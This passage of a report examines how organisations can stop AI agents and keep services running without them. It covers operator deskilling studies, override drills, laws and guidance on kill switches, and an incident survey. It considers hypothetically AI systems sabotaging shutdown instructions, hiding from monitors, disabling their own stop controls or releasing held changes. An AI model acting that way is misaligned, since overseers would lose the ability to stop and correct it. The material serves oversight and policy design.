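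Fable 5 returned in stages. The government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 followed on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Access through the large cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible, so companies that used the model through those platforms could not count on having it back on 1 July. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged return.

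The SOC still has 16,000 unread alerts, some of which may contain signs of an intruder who got in during the outage. The agent can read them all quickly, but if it refers 5% of them to people, the analysts will receive about 800 extra cases, or five days' work for all eight of them on top of the day's alerts. The SOC can instead give the agent the backlog in batches, starting with the protected servers, and keep the extra staff until the last batch is done.

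## Keeping people able to take over

A company can have enough analysts and still find, when the agent stops, that they are out of practice at reading alerts by hand. The better the agent works, the less practice they get. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Usually this means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. According to Bainbridge, taking over requires three things that people acquire only by doing the work:

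- Skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may take over as a beginner.
- Knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall best what they use often, and they remember little from a classroom if they never apply it. The first operators of an automated plant learned by running it manually, but their successors will not have had that chance.
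- A picture of the current situation. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly starts without this picture.

Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Watching the automation is a poor substitute for practice, because even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

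Bainbridge based the argument on reasoning and earlier studies, and did not measure how much skill operators lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, but most of its evidence comes from other kinds of AI use. Researchers have tested the argument more directly in aviation and medicine.

### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted the errors that would have mattered on a real flight.

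The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with the autopilot and its related aids all switched off. When they flew an arrival that way, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds. They missed four speeds when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. A computer normally follows the aircraft's position and starts each new leg of the route. Without it, only one of the 16 pilots completed an arrival, an approach and a go-around with no significant navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

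The researchers also made some instruments give false readings and disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter was faulty, five pilots never checked it against the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

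Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The sample was small, and the copilot had instructions not to offer help, which made the task harder than in a real cockpit. But the contrast between the two kinds of skill fits the results of a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and track their position.

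For a SOC analyst, isolating a computer is like flying by hand for a pilot. It takes a few clicks, and most analysts will probably remember how. Working out whether the computer is infected, and what else the intruder has touched, is more like navigating without the flight computer. So a drill in which analysts only isolate a test machine would check the skill they are least likely to have lost.

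Supervising the agent may not preserve the other skill. Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on and 5% when it was off. Those whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors, though this is only a correlation. Casner and colleagues doubted that people can be trained to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

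### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors did without this help after getting used to it.

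The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres, 795 of them in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. In the second period the AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the first period and 22.4% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

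The drop may have had other causes. The patients were different in the two periods, and the centres carried out almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second. This was mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more people from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

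*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, a somewhat different measure. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

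This result does not rule out a loss as large as the one in Poland, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. They tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore reflect a habit of relying on the AI that wears off once it is gone. This would still be a problem for a SOC, because its analysts rely on their agent until it fails and then need their skills immediately.

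A third study weakens this explanation. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years while AI was in routine use, and that their detection without AI did not decline. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over so long a period could hide a loss. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss unlikely, but a temporary one remains possible.

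### Programmers and security analysts

Most of the newer research concerns people who are learning something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants who mostly had the AI write or fix their code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on how they used it, and those who had it explain things averaged between 65% and 86%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

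*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for 55 students. Those with AI did better on the task but worse on a quiz about it. Twelve of the 29 students with AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 without it. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less initially but did not forget faster.

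These results are more relevant to a SOC's new analysts than to its experienced ones. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI takes over routine alert and log work, junior staff lose the practice they learn from. This argument is by analogy, without data on security staff. Learning with AI can also go well. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who trained with AI later performed better. A SOC could follow the more successful programmers by having new analysts reach their own verdict on an alert before they see the agent's.

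In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some online participants solving fraction problems lost their AI assistant without warning, much as they would in an outage. In the better controlled of two such trials, with 585 people, those who had just lost the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65%. People are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so missed practice and reduced effort are more likely causes. Unlike an analyst facing an intruder, participants lost nothing by giving up, so they had less reason to persist.

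Other experiments find no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people tested immediately after losing access to AI did no worse than those who had never had it, and less educated participants did slightly better. Fan's review of such studies, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), found effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive, depending on how people used the AI.

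There is still no direct evidence on skill loss among the people it matters to most. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked as analysts in a SOC, and the other analysts then used an AI companion for four months. The study covered whether they used it and what it improved, but not how well they worked without it. Software engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) report that when they work with AI, they use a debugger less and break large problems into parts less often. That is evidence of less practice, which may or may not mean less skill. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test with AI for control-room staff, the group Bainbridge had in mind. An organisation that wants to know whether its people are losing skill will have to measure it.

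### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Even skilled people cannot take over if the manual control doesn't work in the conditions the failure creates. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's official investigation traced the accident to a faulty reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The reading made it seem that the nose was far too high, so an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

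The pilots cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing's procedure required. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the switches they normally used to adjust the tail, leaving only a hand wheel connected to the tail by cables. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At that speed, and with the tail so far out of position, the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. About two and a half minutes after the pilots cut the power, the motor was running again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

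The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available at the time, including controlling its speed. Even if that is right, the two pilots could use the wheel only as long as they kept the speed down while facing several false warnings. Simulator practice might not have revealed the problem. In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that software in 737 MAX simulators had failed to reproduce some flight conditions, and it corrected the software.

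An agent's override can have the same weakness. Suppose the analysts block the SOC agent by sending a command to the firewall service. This takes ten seconds when the service isn't busy. During an incident, the agent may already have sent the service 500 commands, and the analysts' block would have to wait behind them. To discover this delay, the team has to test the block while a harmless program floods a copy of the service with commands.

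### What a drill must test

A drill should reproduce the conditions that make an override fail. For the SOC, this means:

1. Real credentials. Analysts should use the accounts and keys they would have in an emergency. A training login would hide an expired password or a role that an administrator has removed.
2. An agent that is actually off. If it keeps running in the background, analysts may rely on it without noticing, for example by sorting alerts on a priority score that it fills in. Switching it off shows which columns go blank.
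3. A realistic load. The drill might send two analysts 60 alerts in a shift, more than they can read, and see whether they choose the right ones.
4. Night staff. The people who wrote the runbook mostly work by day, and a drill at 2 p.m. tests them instead of the two analysts who would be alone at 2 a.m.
5. An unfamiliar fault. Seven of the pilots in the simulator study had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, and they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. The SOC should change the fault each time and not tell the analysts what it will be.
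6. The return to normal. A drill that ends when the agent stops leaves out the cancelled tasks, the handwritten records and the restart.

The team should time both the stop and the restoration. Timing for the stop starts when the fault begins, because noticing the fault is part of the task, and ends when the agent makes its last change in the tools it controls. Timing for the restoration ends when people have reversed the wrong changes and the agent has its powers back.

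### Discussion exercises, live drills and manual work

People can practice the runbook by talking through it in a discussion exercise or by carrying it out in a drill, either live or on a copy of the system. AWS recommends using a copy. Regular manual work, such as the ten critical alerts a day in the sampled fallback, gives people practice between drills. The table assumes that eight analysts each take part in two full-shift drills a year.

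| Method | What it finds well | What it can miss | Alerts each analyst handles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Missing steps, old telephone numbers, disputes over authority | Expired credentials, slow work, lost skill | 0 |
| Drill on a copy | Instructions that do not work, slow work | Faults in the live permissions and connections | About 39 |
| Live drill | Hidden dependencies, missing access | Faults that nobody thought to stage | About 39 |
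| Regular manual work | Declining skill, lapsed permissions | Whether people can stop the agent or cope with a surge | About 450 |

If diagnostic skill fades without frequent use, as the pilot study suggests, two drills a year will do little to preserve it. Manual work gives each analyst more than ten times as much practice. But it does not replace drills, because an analyst who investigates nine alerts a week may never have used the stop key.

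Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, which would suit the SOC. About four critical alerts arrive in an average hour and need 83 minutes of work in total, so the two analysts on duty could handle all the critical alerts for an hour of each shift while the agent dealt with the rest. Staff may even welcome this, as Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them.

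### The costs and risks of live drills

A live drill temporarily removes a working defence. Suppose the SOC switches its agent off for four hours twice a year. At the $2,300 estimated earlier for a four-hour pause, the expected cost is about $4,600 a year. Using six analysts for half a shift per drill, at $500 a day each, adds $3,000, for a total of about $7,600 a year. On these invented figures, the drills break even if they prevent one $100,000 failure every 13 years.

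The calculation leaves out the damage a drill can do. Someone may revoke a key that the nightly backup also uses, or the agent may restart with an old queue. A drill is supposed to expose such faults, and it is better to find them with engineers standing by, but an outage caused by a drill still affects customers. Some systems should not be put through a full live drill. If an agent controls cooling in a chemical plant, the operators should practise on a simulator and test the real controls one at a time, during planned maintenance.

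It makes sense for the SOC to build up its drills in stages, starting with a copy of the agent, then disabling one of the real agent's powers on a weekday morning, then the whole agent, and finally running the drill on a night shift. Someone outside the drill should watch the real alerts and have authority to end the exercise. Everyone also needs a code phrase that means "this is real", because analysts may mistake a genuine attack for part of the drill.

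During the drill, the observer could run a second copy of the agent to catch any attack the analysts miss. The copy would be unable to act, and the analysts would not see its output. It also must not fill in the fields they use, or the drill will no longer show what they lose without the agent.

### What to measure

The SOC could track these measures, with targets that suit its own risks:

| Measure | Example target | What a miss may mean |
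|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of the fault to the agent's last change | 10 minutes on every shift | Weak alarms, slow decisions or a slow stop |
| Analysts who have stopped a test agent with their own key in the past month | All | Lost keys, lapsed permissions |
| Minutes per critical alert by hand | 20 | Too few staff in the fallback plan |
| Share of alerts judged correctly without AI | No lower than before the agent arrived | Fading skill or harder alerts |
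| Time to restore normal service | 8 hours | Poor records, an untested restart |
| Faults from the last drill still unrepaired after 30 days | 0 | Drills that change nothing |

The fourth measure needs a baseline, which the pilot study lacked. A company that has not yet introduced its agent should test its analysts now on past alerts with known answers. A company that already has an agent can still start testing, but it will detect only changes that occur after the first test.

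As with joint failures, a short run of successes proves little. Short tests help because they can be repeated often. If eight analysts each stop a test agent once a month, they make 96 attempts a year, and if all succeed, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 3%. Measuring a change in skill takes even more data. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%, the same size as the drop in the Polish study, would be hard to tell from chance with 100 alerts before and 100 after. It would be clear with 900 in each period, about three months of the daily sample, provided someone establishes the right answer to each alert.

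The company should report results for each shift separately. If the day shift stops the agent in six minutes and the night shift takes 40, the average of 23 minutes describes neither shift. Until the night shift improves, the company can take away the agent's power to isolate servers between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

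## What law and official guidance require

A company whose night shift needs 40 minutes to stop an agent is probably not breaking any law written for AI. Legislators have begun to require that people can stop certain AI systems, but they often merge three duties that an organisation can meet or fail separately:

- *Capability*: people can stop the system.
- *Independence*: the stop still works when the system has failed or is interfering with it.
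- *Continuity*: people can keep an essential service going while the system is off.

A stop button in the SOC agent's own control panel provides only capability. A stop-only key that works through a separate gateway adds independence, but the company still lacks continuity until its analysts can handle the critical alerts by hand. A hospital may have continuity through good paper forms but no way to stop an agent that is editing its records.

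### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main rules on stopping AI systems to those it classes as *high-risk*. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

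Together, the two articles require that people be able to stop the system, but the requirement is loose. Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one, and that no public authority can use the stop button. The deployer judges whether there is a risk using the provider's instructions, and has no independent way to check. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The duty can also pass to a company less able to carry it out, because a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, even if the original developer still runs the model.

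The EU AI Act has no binding rule that an override must work independently of the system it controls. A stop button that depends on the agent's own program seems to satisfy the wording of Article 14, even though it would fail whenever the program did. Recital 73 comes closest to requiring independence, as it calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and impose no duties.

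Under Article 15(4), a system "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so the provider can choose whether to use either. A second copy of the same model could be enough, despite its weaknesses as a backup. The article covers how well the system withstands faults, but not whether the hospital or bank using it can manage without it.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing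 last updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

The SOC agent would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but another recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The Act may therefore require no stop button on an agent that can take a company's payroll servers offline.

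### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider to shut down an AI service if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

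This goes further than the EU Act in one respect: a public authority can act when harm is imminent, without waiting for the company's own assessment. But the same article only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company could ignore the recommendation, later receive a request and have no quick way to carry it out. It is unclear whether the lack of a shutdown function would count as good cause.

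Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread over the whole central government and no particular body is responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to monitor and respond to safety accidents and funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, but it does not add a power to stop a running system. Article 60 contains no rule on independence or continuity.

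### Kill functions for trading algorithms

Financial law is more specific, perhaps because regulators have seen trading software fail at high speed. An EU regulation on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018. Article 12 requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order.

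Cancelling orders does not by itself stop the algorithm from sending more or undo completed trades like Knight Capital's. Article 14 of the regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring a firm's continuity plan to cover how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, how to run the trading system from a backup site, and other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions. The firm must test the plan every year.

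The strongest protection is in the companion regulation for trading venues, 2017/584. As adopted, it required each venue to have its own kill function for use in cases such as when a firm is technically unable to cancel its own orders. This second stop is independent of the firm because it belongs to another organisation and runs on other equipment. An AI agent's operator could arrange something similar by contract. For example, the SOC could have the supplier of its endpoint tool disable the agent's key when an authorised analyst telephones, which would work even if the company's own network and sign-in were down. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for contract terms that grant powers resembling a kill switch.

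The trading rules are a good model for agents that send orders to a few well-defined places. They would be harder to apply to an agent that sends emails, edits documents and runs commands on hundreds of services, because no single service receives all its actions.

### Continuity rules for American health care

HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to have an emergency-mode plan for continuing the critical processes that protect the security of electronic health information. A hospital could therefore meet this requirement and still have no way to triage patients if its AI triage system fails.

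A separate federal rule, which hospitals must follow to receive Medicare payments, comes closer to requiring continuity of care. Hospitals must have an emergency plan, based on an assessment of all kinds of hazards, that covers the services they can provide in an emergency and how they will continue operating. They must also hold exercises twice a year.

Perez reviewed HIPAA's rule and continuity standards for electricity and banking, and found that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The Medicare rule's general duty to continue in an emergency can reasonably be read to cover the loss of an AI system, but a hospital could comply for years by rehearsing only floods and power cuts. An explicit requirement would make it practise for an AI system that is running but giving wrong answers. Neither HIPAA's rule nor the Medicare rule requires an organisation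 to be able to stop an AI system.

### The six-agency guidance on agents

In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies issued voluntary guidance that directly covers AI agents. The full text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies' recommendations include monitoring agents live and being able to interrupt them during a task. They also recommend that, in uncertain situations, an agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person.

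Several of their recommendations would also make a stop more independent:

- Agents should have constraints that they cannot override.
- Several independent monitoring systems should check what agents report against the system logs.
- Agents should run in enclaves from which they cannot write to those logs.
- Designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

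The agencies do not ask for the stop control to have its own network, sign-in or account, so an organisation could follow every item on the list and still lose the control in an ordinary sign-in outage. They also suggest having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy, but this adds little independence if both agents run on the same model.

For continuity, the agencies recommend failover, rollback to earlier versions, and "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. These measures mostly aim to keep the automated system running in some form. The agencies do not recommend a manual fallback, although CISA's separate guidance on industrial control systems does. The agencies may have thought one unnecessary, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But organisations increasingly use agents for mission-critical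 work, where a manual fallback is most needed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create the first federal duty to be able to stop an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House on 23 July 2026. Perez, writing in October, records no step beyond its referral to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

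The bill applies to large AI companies. A company is covered if it offers others access to a system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, and if it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. Each company would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop *inference*, the running of the model to produce output;
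2. end users' access to the system;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, including any of these steps, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control.

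A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies this by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey the order in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that just meets the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

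The bill imposes a strong duty to have this capability, but it does not require the control to be independent of the system. This matters because the system's sabotage of a shutdown is one of the events that allow the Secretary to issue an order. The Secretary would then be ordering the company to use a control that the system may have just disabled. Requiring that the control share no credentials or software with the system would address this directly.

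The continuity clause is weaker still. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider, but need not impose, a requirement that companies be able to move work that depends on the technology to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An earlier version may share the fault that led to the order, and many customers could not switch to it overnight. A hospital would not be guaranteed any minimum notice before losing its model.

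Lieu, quoted by the trade publication CFO Dive, says AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions and cyber defence. Supporters of the bill argue that someone should therefore be able to halt a system that is doing great harm, even if its owner hesitates. Several AI safety organisations have endorsed the bill. Perez notes that it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running, and the only one to require companies to preserve the model and its records when they stop it.

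*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that, for AI kill switches generally, it remains unclear who triggers them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who would hold the power but defines very broadly when it could be used. Loss of control includes any case outside testing in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, with no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, that might cover an agent that reorganizes the wrong folder. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but a company would still have to report the incident within 15 days.

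The bill may also come into play too late. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that a covered incident has already occurred. This is partly offset because sabotage and concealment count as covered incidents, and they may come before any damage. But if the first sign of trouble is a runaway agent emptying bank accounts, the Secretary must still consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, so the operator will usually have to stop the agent long before then.

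Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service, and that it does not cover the companies that run the agent's program or its connections to tools. It would also do little about models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot stop copies from running on other people's machines.

| Instrument | Capability | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
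| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in a non-binding recital | Optional backup plans |
| Korea, Article 60 | Binding once an agency asks, but building the function is voluntary | None | None |
| EU trading rules | Binding | Partial: venues can cancel a firm's orders | Binding plans for trading systems and open positions |
| US health-care rules | None | None | Binding emergency plans, not specific to AI |
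| Six-agency guidance | Recommended | Recommended for constraints, monitoring and logs | Failover recommended, manual work not mentioned |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Would bind large AI companies | None | The Secretary must consider it |

### Perez's survey of 40 instruments

Perez examined 40 instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Perez looked for three kinds of binding provision: a power for public authorities to order a halt, a duty on private parties to carry one out, and a requirement to build systems so that they can be halted. Only seven instruments had any of these. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

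Even this count overstates how developed the law is, because only three of the seven, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

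No single halt stops everything, yet none of the 40 instruments provides for stopping an agent at several of the places where it can be halted together. None specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or release, but do not commit the companies to being able to interrupt a model already in use.

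Perez's survey leaves out laws that regulate an existing activity into which companies have brought AI, such as vehicle codes. The EU trading rules and the American health-care rules are of this kind, so the figure of seven covers only AI law, not all the law that might stop an AI system. Other laws matter in practice, since regulators used older powers in several cases in the incident study. The US aviation authority, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without any AI statute.

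### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop questions about whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400 incidents, using the same summaries and news reports.

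The models gave the same answer to the first question in 91% of incidents. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213. In these, the models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of cases, and about whether a stop was possible in 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by personal judgement in the hard cases and by fixed rules in the rest. Perez had registered this procedure before applying it to the whole set.

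In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud companies in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32.

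Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 were cases in which someone had a stop available and did not use it, like the riders at Davis station. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez classed the gap as legal or institutional if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and as technical if someone would have had to build the means. Overall, 506 gaps were legal and 126 technical, but the balance varied greatly:

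| Incidents with a missing stop | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agentic systems, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row seems to support a duty of capability for agents, but only six of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. A technical gap can also be something other than a missing stop control. Perez's examples are a Tesla that failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and a security robot that ran into a child. Both lacked technology to detect the hazard in real time, so a better emergency button would not have helped unless somebody had noticed the danger in time.

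The high share of gaps classed as legal, 80%, depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to class harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Perez acknowledges that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical. The rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Reclassifying all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to 41%. Perez reclassifies only the 78 disagreements that the rule settled and gets 68%. Neither change would overturn the finding about agents, which already points to technical gaps.

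Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five. These cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the error rate in the whole set is probably lower, but nobody has measured it. The models were even less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, which weakens the finding that agents were stopped more often (32% of incidents) than non-agentic tools (18%).

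A more basic limit is that the database, like published outage reports, tends to leave out successful stops that drew little attention, so the 80% does not mean that people fail to stop four in five misbehaving AI systems. Perez's main questions also cover only whether a stop happened and whether one was possible, not whether the stopping mechanism shared parts with the system or whether the service continued afterwards. The study therefore offers little evidence about independence or continuity.

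### Perez's proposals and the objections to them

Perez proposes two layers of law, one to make dangerous systems easier to stop and another to limit the damage when a stop fails.

For the first layer, companies that control parts of an agentic system would have to keep the ability to stop it at those parts and agree on a plan before the agent goes into use. A public authority could order computing providers, gateways and model hosts to interrupt a specified agent when serious harm is imminent. Perez also wants the mechanism that checks and enforces a stop command to be independent of the agent, which would fill the gap in H.R. 9917.

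The second layer has three main parts. Where an agent controls physical equipment, the supplier would have to fit a marked *manual control* that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide the people they serve with a *minimum service* during an AI interruption, at a level set separately for each sector. For certain actions, the law would require *delayed finality*, an interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a database would keep deleted records recoverable.

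Delayed finality can be put in numbers with the earlier formula for changes made by a runaway agent. If each change becomes irreversible only after *h* seconds, then:

irreversible changes = *r* × (*d* + *e* − *h*), or zero if *h* is longer than *d* + *e*

The agent that made two changes a second had made 620 by the time a gateway block took effect, after five minutes and ten seconds. With a five-minute hold on each change, 20 would already be permanent. A ten-minute hold would keep any from becoming permanent, provided people cancelled the held changes within the next few minutes. The hold must run in a system the agent cannot control, because otherwise the agent could release the changes itself. Perez proposes protecting essential records in a similar way, by keeping offline copies that the agent cannot reach.

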